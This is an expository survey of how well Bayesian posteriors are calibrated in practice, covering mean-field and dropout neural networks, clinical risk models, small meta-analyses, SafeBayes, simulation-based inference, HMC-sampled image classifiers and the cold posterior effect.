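The argument that predictions improve requires the posterior to shrink to a point. A neural network with more weights than observations fails Wang and Blei's conditions in two ways. The data leave most directions in weight space undetermined, so the posterior stays wide in them. The network also has no unique θ*, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

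*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) studies the opposite limit, in which the data stay fixed and the network gets wider. It assumes normal noise, independent standard normal priors on the weights, and an odd activation function (f(−x) = −f(x)) such as tanh. As the width grows, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation approach those of the prior, while the exact posterior continues to learn from the data.

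The proof for one hidden layer is short. The prior belongs to the mean-field family, so the best q must score at least as well as the prior on the sum that variational inference minimises. It can therefore move away from the prior only as far as the improved fit to the data pays for, which puts a ceiling on KL(q ‖ prior) that does not depend on the width. But the mean prediction can differ from the prior's by at most

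constant × KL(q ‖ prior)/√M,

so it returns to the prior mean as M grows. In a network trained on two observations, at −1 and +1, mean predictions were within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width exceeded 1,000.

The bounds are too loose to be of much use for networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer, the theorem applies only when the width M is much larger than the square of the number of observations, so 1,000 observations would require a width far above a million. The theorem also excludes the popular ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Coker and colleagues construct a data set on which a wide ReLU network does not return to the prior. In their experiments, though, wider networks fitted the data worse with ReLU as well as with the other activation they tested.

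### Between two clusters of data

Suppose someone has measured an outcome at low and high temperatures but never in between. A sensible model's predictions would be more uncertain in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some approximations cannot represent this extra uncertainty, whatever the data.

Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and independent normal distributions over the weights. Let r be a point on the line segment between p and q. Suppose that the segment passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than either end. Then

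Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q),

where f is the network's output without noise. The same bound holds if the segment crosses a plane where one input is zero, at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than either end. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 at such a point between them.

For Monte Carlo dropout, which switches hidden units off at random and treats the varying outputs as uncertainty, the variance is a convex function of the input. It can therefore never be higher between two points than at the worse of them. (This assumes that dropout leaves the inputs alone.)

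The problem comes from treating the weights as independent. With the first layer fixed, the variance of the output is then a constant plus one term for each hidden unit. Each term is the variance of the unit's output weight times the square of its activation, which for a ReLU is a convex function of the input. The sum is therefore convex too, so the variance cannot peak between two inputs. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, which could produce a peak. The theorems apply to every distribution in the family, so a better prior or optimiser cannot help.

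The limitation matters only if the exact posterior has the peak, which it does not in linear regression. To check this for neural networks, Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of data using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and also computed the exact solution for an infinitely wide network. Both were markedly more uncertain between the clusters, while the mean-field and dropout approximations were as confident there as at the data.

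#### Does depth solve it?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that deep networks do not need correlated weights, because depth creates the correlations. Suppose a signal passes through a weight u and then through either v₁ or v₂, all three independent with mean 1. If u has variance 0.09 and v₁ and v₂ each have variance 0.01, the products uv₁ and uv₂ have a correlation of 0.89. Farquhar and colleagues prove that in a linear network, three layers of independent weights are enough to allow correlations between every pair of entries in the combined matrix. They partly extend this result to networks with piecewise linear activations. They also prove that, under some continuity conditions, a network with two hidden layers and independent weights can match any posterior predictive distribution as closely as desired if the second layer is wide enough.

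Foong and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the mean and variance of a network with two hidden layers, so the two groups agree that depth removes the restriction in principle. The remaining dispute is whether variational inference finds these good approximations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that it does, and that the approximations may have a poor ELBO.

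Their evidence comes partly from networks with about 1,000 weights. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw samples around one peak of the posterior, then fitted normal distributions to the samples, with and without correlations between weights. Leaving out the correlations worsened the approximation in shallow networks but made little difference in deep ones. They also cite mean-field methods that do about as well as more complex ones on image data.

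Foong and colleagues instead compared predictions. At 300 points along a line through their two clusters, mean-field and dropout standard deviations were often ten times too small in the gap, and adding layers did not help. When they started the optimisation from an approximation with the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. This evidence is more relevant to calibration because a small error in the distribution of weights does not guarantee a small error in predictions. However, it comes from small problems with few inputs, and the failure is not universal. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that mean-field networks with three hidden layers of 100 units showed substantial uncertainty in a gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

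The missing uncertainty can also mislead someone deciding what to measure next. Foong and colleagues used each method to choose 50 additional training points from a naval data set, picking the most uncertain point each time. With the exact infinite-width solution, this reduced test error from 0.12 under random selection to 0.04. With a one-hidden-layer mean-field network, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, about as bad as always predicting the average, because it never sampled many of the clusters near the centre. With four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty gave about the same error as random selection (0.31 against 0.32).

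#### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, an older method, fits a normal distribution at the posterior's peak, with a precision matrix equal to the curvature of the negative log posterior there. It is exact when the posterior is normal, so in the two-parameter example it gives the correct variances of 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference. It can be poor for other posteriors because it uses only the shape at one peak.

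*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a Laplace approximation that also linearises the network around the peak represented uncertainty in gaps in the data far better than mean-field inference, in networks with 50 hidden units per layer. The method is hard to scale because a network with a million weights has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries. Keeping only the diagonal reduces this to a million, but for a normal posterior with precision matrix Λ, the resulting variances are 1/Λᵢᵢ, the same as those of the mean-field approximation.

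## Simulations in which the truth is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true value of a quantity such as a treatment effect, generates thousands of datasets from it and counts how many of the resulting credible intervals contain it. With 10,000 datasets, the standard error of a measured coverage of 95 percent is about 0.2 percentage points. The researcher can also make one part of the analysis wrong, such as the prior, while keeping the rest right. Real data rarely allow this, and they don't allow the coverage check because the true effect is unknown.

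A simulation cannot show how common each fault is in practice, because the researcher decides how wrong the prior or the likelihood will be. The researcher's choice of truth can also favour one method. For instance, if the true coefficients come from a normal distribution, a normal prior has an advantage it may not have on real data.

### Risk predictions from small samples

Doctors often estimate a patient's risk with logistic regression, usually as a plug-in prediction from one set of coefficients. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, compared this with the posterior mean, which averages the risk over the posterior for the coefficients. Averaging changes the prediction here, unlike for a single toss of the bent coin, because risk is a curved function of the coefficients. One of their models gives a 61-year-old heart-attack patient a plug-in risk of death of 3.2 percent,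 with a 95 percent credible interval from 1.1 to 8.5 percent. The interval extends further above the plug-in risk than below it, so the average is higher, at 3.6 percent. In general, averaging moves risks towards 50 percent, and moves the most extreme ones furthest on the log-odds scale.

Their first simulation used GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments with 40,830 patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They repeatedly drew samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 patients, 500 times for each size, fitted a model with seven predictors, and tested it on the patients left out. The smallest samples had only about 17 deaths. They used four priors:

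- a flat prior
- the Jeffreys prior, which shrinks coefficients slightly
- a log-F prior, which gives each predictor's odds ratio a 95 percent chance of lying between 1/39 and 39
- a normal prior whose width the data determine (Bayesian ridge)

The main measure was net benefit, which scores the decisions a model leads to. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 2 percent, each treated patient who would have died counts as 1, and each patient treated unnecessarily counts as −2/98. Sadatsafavi and Riley estimated how many patients a plug-in model would need in order to match the net benefit of the posterior mean from 250 patients.

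| Prior | Treat above 2% | Treat above 5% | Treat above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 520 | 369 | 273 |
| Jeffreys | 327 | 279 | 266 |
| Log-F | 401 | 356 | 338 |
| Bayesian ridge | 295 | 278 | 308 |

With 1,000 patients the equivalent sizes were between 1,067 and 1,392, so the advantage was proportionally smaller.

The gains are largest for the flat prior, partly because its plug-in predictions are so poor. At the 2 percent threshold with 250 patients, they did worse than treating everyone. A better prior recovers much of this loss without averaging. At the 5 percent threshold, the standardised net benefit (the improvement over treating everyone or no one, divided by the death rate) was 0.192 for the flat plug-in and 0.211 for the log-F plug-in. Averaging raised the log-F figure to 0.233, so the prior and the averaging contributed about equally. Frequentist ridge regression, a stronger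 baseline than the flat plug-in, scored 0.194.

The second simulation used invented populations, so the true risks were known. Its 81 designs combined three outcome frequencies (5, 15 and 30 percent), three sizes of true model, three sizes of fitted model, and three amounts of data, from 2.5 to 10 events per predictor. Sadatsafavi and Riley drew the true coefficients from a Laplace distribution to avoid favouring the normal prior.

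Averaging improved the calibration slope but worsened the observed-to-expected ratio (the number of events divided by the number predicted). In the smallest samples, the slope moved about 0.05 closer to 1 and the ratio about 0.05 further below 1. Averaging pulled risks towards 50 percent, and because most of them were below 50 percent, this raised the total number of predicted events. The Jeffreys prior also pulls risks towards 50 percent, and it gave the lowest ratios, though the median stayed above 0.9.

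This also affected decisions. With 2.5 events per predictor and the Jeffreys prior, replacing the plug-in with the posterior mean helped as much as having 56 percent more data when the treatment threshold was at the 25th percentile of true risk, and 14.5 percent more at the median. At the 75th percentile, the posterior mean did worse than the plug-in for all four priors and all three amounts of data. With the flat prior and the least data, net benefit fell from 0.095 to 0.082. A likely reason is that overfitted models understate low risks and overstate high ones, so raising all the risks corrects the low ones but makes many of the high ones less accurate.

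Treating when the posterior mean risk exceeds the threshold is optimal on average if the posterior is right. None of the four priors matched the distribution of the true coefficients, so the loss does not contradict decision theory. Frequentist ridge regression also did relatively better here than on the GUSTO-I data. At the highest threshold with the least data, it beat the posterior mean under all four priors.

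The 95 percent intervals for individual risks had close to the intended coverage, containing the true values 91.7 to 95.5 percent of the time on average, with Bayesian ridge lowest. Sadatsafavi and Riley used a Laplace approximation to fit the models with all four priors. When they instead fitted a Bayesian ridge model by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from the exact posterior, coverage was 94.1 to 95.1 percent, so the approximation probably caused most of the shortfall.

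These figures are only partly reassuring. When the fitted model was wrong, Sadatsafavi and Riley measured coverage against the pseudo-true risks, the best that the model could express, rather than each patient's actual risk. The figures are also averages, and coverage varied between simulated data sets with a standard deviation of 6 to 13 percentage points, because all of a model's predictions share the same errors in its coefficients.

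### Meta-analyses of two or three studies

Meta-analysis is a harder test of the prior, because each study counts as only one observation of how much treatment effects vary between studies. Meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of healthcare reviews include a median of three studies, according to *Meta-analysis with Jeffreys priors*.

The usual model treats the estimate from study j as normal with mean μ and variance sⱼ² + τ², where μ is the average effect, sⱼ is the study's own standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between studies. The standard plug-in interval treats the estimate of τ as exact. With two studies so large that their own errors are negligible, this interval is their average plus or minus 1.96 times half the gap between them. It covers μ only 70 percent of the time, because two studies can agree by luck, which makes the interval too narrow. A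 multiplier of 12.7 is needed for 95 percent coverage. The example of five normal measurements has the same problem, but the undercoverage is much worse here.

With smaller studies, the estimate of τ is often exactly zero. In *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) simulated pairs of studies with 25 patients each and a substantial τ of 0.5 on the log-odds-ratio scale. The estimate was zero in 47 percent of the pairs, and the plug-in interval for those pairs therefore allowed for no variation between studies.

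A Bayesian analysis averages over τ instead. In *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016), the same group ran 10,000 simulations modelled on each of two real meta-analyses of drugs given to children after liver transplants. Their priors for τ were half-normal (the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero). The Knapp–Hartung method is a frequentist correction that uses multipliers from the t distribution.

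| Method | Coverage (and mean length), six studies, τ = 0.5 | Coverage (and mean length), three studies, τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 93.1% (1.28) | 91.7% (2.51) |
| Knapp–Hartung | 98.0% (1.71) | 99.9% (5.58) |
| Bayesian, τ uniform from 0 to 4 | 99.0% (1.91) | 100.0% (4.84) |
| Bayesian, half-normal, scale 1 | 97.8% (1.55) | 98.0% (3.00) |
| Bayesian, half-normal, scale 0.5 | 95.5% (1.30) | 94.2% (2.38) |

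With three studies, the narrower half-normal prior gave shorter intervals than the plug-in method, and they covered μ more often. The Knapp–Hartung intervals almost always covered μ but were so wide that they were nearly useless. At their average length of 5.58, the upper limit for the odds ratio is about 265 times the lower limit, compared with 11 times for the narrower half-normal prior. The uniform prior was also too cautious, because it puts half its probability on values of τ above 2. At such values, a treatment with no average effect could multiply the odds of an event by 50 in one trial and divide them by 50 in another.

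The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 did well partly because both true values of τ were within its plausible range, which extends to about 1.1. In the simulations of two studies, its coverage was reasonable for τ up to 0.5 but fell considerably at larger values. Friede and colleagues say this is expected, because coverage is guaranteed only on average over the prior. They recommend half-normal priors with scale 0.5 or 1 for log odds ratios in rare diseases, and cite evidence from past meta-analyses that such values of τ are typical. The recommendation depends on that evidence, because the simulations don't show which values of τ are common.

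Later simulations gave mostly similar results. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (2018) found that Bayesian intervals had better coverage than frequentist intervals based on normal approximations in every scenario except some with very large variation between studies. Predicting the effect in a new study is harder, because the width of the prediction interval depends directly on τ. In *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, most priors gave intervals that covered too often when τ² was 0.01. With 15 studies and τ² of at least 0.1, several vague priors gave coverage close to 95 percent.

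### Default priors in a regression with 20 parameters

Psychologists often use default priors for convenience. Liu and colleagues tested this practice on a regression in which the predictors affect both the average outcome and the amount of noise. They simulated 512 data sets per condition, each with 100 observations, and the model had either 6 or 20 parameters. One prior was a fairly narrow t distribution with scale 0.5, and the other was very wide, with scale 25.

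When the true parameters came from the narrow prior, MCMC inference with that prior was valid, as theory predicts. With 6 parameters, the results were mostly acceptable even when the prior was wrong. With 20 parameters and a wrong prior, the joint credible regions contained the true values too rarely, as did the intervals for some individual parameters. When the true parameters were moderate and random, both priors were wrong, but the wide prior gave worse joint regions than the narrow one.

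When the true parameters came from the narrow prior and there were 20 of them, MCMC failed to converge in 142 to 150 of the 512 data sets, and the main MCMC results leave those out. But in a second simulation, of factor analysis (which explains correlations between measurements by a hidden common cause), MCMC converged every time and the inference generally remained valid, though some intervals were too wide.

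Liu and colleagues' correction ignores the posterior probability of a region and measures its error rate directly:

1. Start with a region around the estimate, and pick a parameter value on its boundary.
2. Simulate new data sets from that value. Count how often the value is at least as far from the new estimate, in standard-error units, as it is from the original one.
3. Search the boundary for the value with the highest such frequency.
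4. If that frequency is 5 percent, report the region as a 95 percent region.

If the search succeeds and the likelihood is right, the corrected region has at least 95 percent coverage at every parameter value. In the simulations, the corrected regions were valid in almost every condition. In the factor analysis, they were also less conservative than the ordinary regions in cases where the ordinary regions were too wide.

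The correction can change conclusions. In data on 82 patients hospitalised for depression, the ordinary posterior gave strong evidence that the spread of depression scores changed with fatalism, the belief that events are predetermined, but after the correction the evidence was only moderate. The wider intervals also make real effects harder to detect, and the method requires a long search with many simulated data sets. It does not protect against a wrong likelihood.

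### Fifty points at zero

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, construct a regression in which a small error in the likelihood seriously harms Bayesian inference. They toss a fair coin for each observation. If it lands heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise with mean 0 and fixed variance. If it lands tails, x and y are both 0. The average of y is therefore zero at every x, and about half the points lie exactly on the correct line.

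The analyst fits polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and averages over them. The model contains the right line, and the prior gives the simplest polynomial substantial weight. The model's only fault is that it assumes the same amount of noise at every x. But with 100 observations, the posterior mean is a wiggly curve that predicts badly. In related experiments with many independent predictors instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the data grew.

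The points at zero make the noise look smaller than it is elsewhere, so the model fits some of the noise in the other points as if it were signal. This mistake improves the log score. Suppose the noisy points have variance 1. The best single member of the model is a flat line with variance 0.5 everywhere, which is too large at x = 0 and too small elsewhere. A mixture of many wiggly curves, each with noise variance 0.1, can get much closer to the truth. If the curves all pass through zero at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere with variance 0.9, the mixture's predictions have variance 0.1 at x = 0 and 1 elsewhere.

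| Predictor | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Best single member (flat line) | 1.07 |
| Mixture of wiggly curves | 0.59 |
| Average wiggly curve on its own | 4.52 |

With so many possible terms, the posterior can stay spread over many curves instead of settling on the flat line. Bayesian model averaging favours sets of curves whose combined predictions have a good log score, even if each curve is far from the right line. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is fine if only the log score matters, but it gives poor estimates of the average of y and of how large the errors will be.

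They call a model reliable if its predicted average squared error matches the actual one. The flat line with variance 0.5 is reliable, because its squared error averages 0 at half the points and 1 at the others. The standard posterior did much worse on both reliability and squared error. But a reliable model's intervals can still have the wrong coverage. The flat line's 95 percent predictive interval covers all the points at zero and 83.4 percent of the others, or 91.7 percent overall.

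Their remedy, SafeBayes, uses a power posterior and learns its exponent, the learning rate, from the data. For each candidate rate, it predicts each observation in turn from those before it. The basic version scores the average log loss of the individual curves, rather than the loss of their mixture, and selects the rate with the lowest total. In the table above, the flat line would score much better under this rule. With 100 observations, SafeBayes selected a rate of about 0.4, so the data had about as much weight as 40 observations normally would, and a better fit from extra terms mattered less relative to the prior. The resulting curve was close to the correct line.

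Grünwald and van Ommen also ran standard Bayes on the noisy points alone, for which the model is correct, and it performed very well. Discarding about fifty noise-free observations therefore improved the predictions. When the model was correct for all the data, SafeBayes was hardly worse than standard Bayes and sometimes better.

Like the Bayesian methods, cross-validation and two common criteria for choosing between models, AIC and BIC, had serious problems. Choosing the learning rate by maximising the marginal likelihood, the usual Bayesian method, did not help nearly enough, because it relies on the same log score. In ridge regression with a fixed noise variance, ordinary cross-validation on squared error worked about as well as SafeBayes, which is very similar.

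In further experiments with other priors, other true functions, and easy points near zero rather than exactly at zero, most versions of SafeBayes consistently beat standard Bayes when the model was wrong. The paper cautions that whether similar failures occur in real data "needs further study", and presents the example mainly as a demonstration of what can happen in principle. Noise often varies with x in real data, but it is uncommon for half the observations to have no noise.

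### Posteriors learned from simulators

Some scientific models exist only as computer programs. A program can simulate the gravitational waves from two colliding black holes of given masses, but nobody can write down the probability of a particular signal. Simulation-based inference approximates the posterior by running the program many times. In neural posterior estimation, for example, researchers draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from each draw, and train a neural network to turn data into a distribution over parameters.

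Simulations in which the truth is known can isolate errors in the approximation. If the test parameters come from the prior and the test data from the simulator, the prior and the likelihood are both correct by construction. Any shortfall in average coverage beyond sampling error must then come from the approximation.

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) reports this test on seven problems, including black-hole masses, dark matter, an epidemic and a queue. Each method used between about 1,000 and 131,000 simulations. Every method produced overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worse with fewer simulations, but a large number did not guarantee good coverage.

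Neural posterior estimation can be overconfident because its network is trained on a limited number of simulations and can overfit them, concentrating too much probability near the parameters that produced them. This can happen even though the method minimises KL(p ‖ q), averaged over data sets, which is the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that gave the correct variances in the example of two correlated parameters.

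Methods that concentrate on one observed data set tended to be less reliable than those that learn a posterior for every possible data set. Many of them work in rounds, using the current approximation to decide which parameters to simulate next. If an early round wrongly rules out plausible values, later rounds may never simulate them, and the error can grow. Hermans and colleagues suggest that this may explain the lower reliability, but they did not test it separately.

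Older methods without neural networks failed too. Approximate Bayesian computation keeps the parameters whose simulated data come close enough to the real data. Accepting imperfect matches can make the posterior too wide, and can also shift it away from the truth.

Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average, though some of these ensembles were still overconfident. The networks disagree most where the simulations provide little information, so their average is wider there. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations did not always help, perhaps because each network then had fewer distinct examples to train on.

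The test measures coverage averaged over the prior, so a method can pass while being overconfident for some data sets and too cautious for others. A method that ignores the data and always returns the prior would also pass. The test takes a lot of computation for methods that handle one data set at a time, since each of the 300 test data sets needs its own analysis. On the common problems, one such method took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with about 200 for a method that learns all posteriors at once. The problems had at most three parameters of interest, and Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse results with more.

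They argue that approximations should err on the side of being too wide, because wrongly excluding the true value can mislead later research, while failing to exclude a false one does less harm. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits the study and defends this as a more realistic goal than a perfect approximation. It also notes that researchers have since started using score-based methods and other generative models. The original tests did not include these newer methods, so the results are not evidence about them. The tests also leave out any gap between the simulator and reality, which would add a wrong likelihood to the errors of the approximation.

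## Neural-network experiments with near-exact posteriors and altered temperatures

Most Bayesian neural networks use rough approximations to the posterior. When their predictions are miscalibrated, it is hard to tell whether the approximation, the prior or the likelihood is the cause. Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) largely remove the approximation error, so any remaining miscalibration probably comes from the prior or the likelihood. In one very large experiment, HMC was more accurate on ordinary test images than methods that need less computation, but it was no better calibrated than most of them and did badly on corrupted images. In other experiments, networks often predicted better with a posterior much sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives, and researchers still disagree about why.

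### Sixty million passes through the data

HMC treats a network's weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape, where lower ground means higher posterior probability. To draw a sample, it gives the ball a random push, simulates its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the simulation's errors.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run HMC on a 20-layer image classifier (a ResNet-20) and a text network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, which divides evenly among the chips. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, each using all the training images. They ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the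 first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network.

The experiments also avoided data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image, and batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. Both are common techniques that make the likelihood hard to interpret.

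They checked convergence with R̂, which compares the variation across all three chains with the variation within each one. A value near 1 means that the results from one chain vary about as much as the results from all three together. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on the film reviews. It was much larger for some individual weights, so the chains had not explored the whole space of weights. That matters less for calibration, which depends only on the predictions, but no check can rule out that all three chains missed the same important region.

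| Method | Accuracy, clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Distance from HMC's predictions, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 (one chain against the other two) |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field approximation | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |

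Langevin sampling is related to HMC but needs less computation because it uses small batches of data and omits the accept-or-reject step. The distance in the last column is the total variation between two methods' class probabilities, averaged over the test images. By this measure, deep ensembles were closer to the near-exact posterior predictive than the mean-field approximation was, though many people regard ensembles as non-Bayesian.

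HMC had the best accuracy and log score on CIFAR-10, on its 100-class version CIFAR-100, and on the film reviews. But its ECE was only about as good as that of the other methods, except for the single network, which had the worst ECE on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the single network was very overconfident, while every other method, including HMC, was underconfident. Deep ensembles and the mean-field approximation were the best calibrated.

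Since the HMC chains largely agreed, the prior or the likelihood probably caused most of HMC's underconfidence. The mean-field approximation was further from HMC's predictions but better calibrated, which suggests its errors partly cancelled the model's.

The single network was also a weak baseline because it was trained without data augmentation. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained a similar network with augmentation on all 50,000 images and got 92.2 percent accuracy, more than HMC's 89.6 percent.

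Changing the prior on the weights made little difference. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.029 with a normal prior, 0.025 with a mixture of two normals, and 0.024 with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails. Accuracy was between 86.3 and 86.9 percent for all three. A wide range of prior variances also worked well. This may be because wide priors make nearly every sampled network overconfident, but the average of their predictions need not be. For some photographs, the samples alternated between giving the true label a probability near 1 and one near 0. If 70 percent of the samples give a label a probability of 99 percent and the rest give it 1 percent, the average is about 70 percent.

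*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) removes sampling error by restricting the inner weights to a fixed list of values. The posterior predictive is then exactly a mixture of normal distributions. In some settings this mixture has several peaks, which a single normal approximation would miss. The peaks come from networks that all fit the training data well.

### Random weights and corrupted images

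The corrupted images in the table come from a standard test set that applies 16 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five intensities. HMC's accuracy fell to about the same level as the single network's, well below the other methods. Under the strongest pixelation, which still leaves the images recognisable to people, HMC was 44 percent accurate, compared with 69 percent for a single network. HMC's log score was also poor, and the ECE results were mixed.

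*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by an overlapping team, explains the loss of accuracy. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black in every training image. Black is stored as zero, so the weights that multiply these pixels have no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, however many training images there are. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead pushes the weight to zero, where the prior density is highest.

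Suppose there are 100 of these pixels, the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1, and corruption raises all of the pixels from 0 to 1. The input to a hidden unit then changes by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1 × √100 = 1 in each posterior sample, but does not change in the single network. In a linear model, the random changes would average out to zero and only make the prediction more uncertain, but in a ReLU network they do not cancel, so the average prediction changes too.

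The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data, for example when two neighbouring pixels always match. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digits. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least harmed the HMC average much more than it harmed a single network. The two methods were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most.

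This is a failure of the prior. If labels depended on the border pixels in the random way the prior implies, HMC's uncertainty about corrupted digits would be appropriate, but the labels of real digits don't depend on those pixels. More training data of the same kind cannot correct the prior, because the likelihood doesn't depend on the weights attached to those pixels.

#### Why worse approximations did better

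A deep ensemble averages networks whose unused weights are all close to zero, so it mostly avoids the problem. The mean-field approximation partly avoids it because of its usual error. Take two pixels that always match in training. The data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. If each weight has prior variance 1, the difference has variance 2 in both the prior and the exact posterior. Suppose the data are strong enough to reduce the mean-field variance of each weight to 0.01. Since the approximation treats the weights as independent, the variance of the difference falls to 0.02. (This does not help with a pixel that is always black, where the mean-field approximation can match the prior exactly.)

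All three methods were about 98 percent accurate on clean digits. With Gaussian noise, accuracy fell to 43 percent for HMC, 63 percent for the mean-field approximation and 71 percent for a single network. With altered brightness, it fell to 22, 69 and 51 percent respectively.

Very small training sets cause a similar problem, because there are many directions along which their inputs do not vary. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53 percent accurate and a single network was 66 percent accurate. With 1,000 digits, both were 90 percent accurate.

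#### A prior that follows the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that is narrow in the directions the training data do not cover. It is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs vary a lot, the prior variance is large. In a direction where they do not vary at all, it is only ε, so the random weights there are tiny. The prior depends on the training images but not on their labels.

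On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this prior gave the best accuracy, log score and ECE of the Bayesian networks tested. It was also the only one that consistently matched deep ensembles on log score and ECE. With a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33 to 58 percent, and under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, from 91 to 97 percent.

The first prior helped with some kinds of corruption, but not much with brightness or fog on MNIST, which shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant to every pixel changes an image filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior, which pulls this sum towards zero, greatly improved accuracy under both brightness and fog, but not under Gaussian noise.

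The covariance prior can also make predictions worse. In one test, ten pixels revealed the label of every training image but not of the test images. Those pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights. It reduced a fully connected network's accuracy from 91 to 87 percent and its log score from −0.60 to −1.15.

### The cold posterior effect

A cold posterior raises the whole posterior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1:

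p_T(θ | data) ∝ [p(data | θ) × p(θ)]^(1/T).

At T = 0.1, this is the same as counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable weights. Many papers raise only the likelihood to the power 1/T and leave the prior alone, which they call tempering. With normal priors, the two methods are equivalent if the prior variance changes to match. (Not everyone uses the word "cold" this way. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) uses it for a flattened likelihood, which gives the data less weight. Its gradual tempering procedure had left only one network with meaningful weight in the average.)

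Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to the effect with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text network on film reviews. They used a form of Langevin sampling for both. At T = 1, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and log loss improved substantially at temperatures below 0.1, and the cold posteriors also had a better Brier score and ECE. Even at T = 0.0001, where each image counts as 10,000 images, the average predicted better than the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

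If the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all correct, no temperature can have a better expected log score than T = 1, so the effect means that at least one of them is wrong. A wrong likelihood can make the posterior either too narrow or too wide. This is why Grünwald and van Ommen could remedy a wrong likelihood by giving the data less weight, while these networks do better when the data have more weight.

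#### Is the sampler at fault?

Wenzel and colleagues tested their sampler on artificial data generated by small networks drawn from the prior. They fitted the same kind of network, so the prior and likelihood were correct. Their sampler closely matched HMC, and T = 1 was best. On the real data, T below 1 remained best at every batch size they tried. These results make it unlikely that sampling errors explain the whole advantage of T below 1, although HMC was feasible only for networks with one to three layers of ten hidden units.

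The film reviews are a weaker case. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings, Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5 percent accuracy at T = 1, compared with 81 percent in the original paper. When they ran HMC at six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log score, but colder posteriors gave a slightly better ECE. The best temperature can therefore depend on the measure, even with the same network and data.

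A cruder approximation can cause a cold posterior effect by itself. The mean-field approximation often makes predictions too uncertain near the training data, and in some of Odgers and colleagues' examples a suitable cold temperature recovered the exact posterior predictive. For normal posteriors, cooling the whole posterior leaves the approximation's mean unchanged. Tempering only the likelihood moves the mean, so it can improve the uncertainty estimates while making the central prediction worse.

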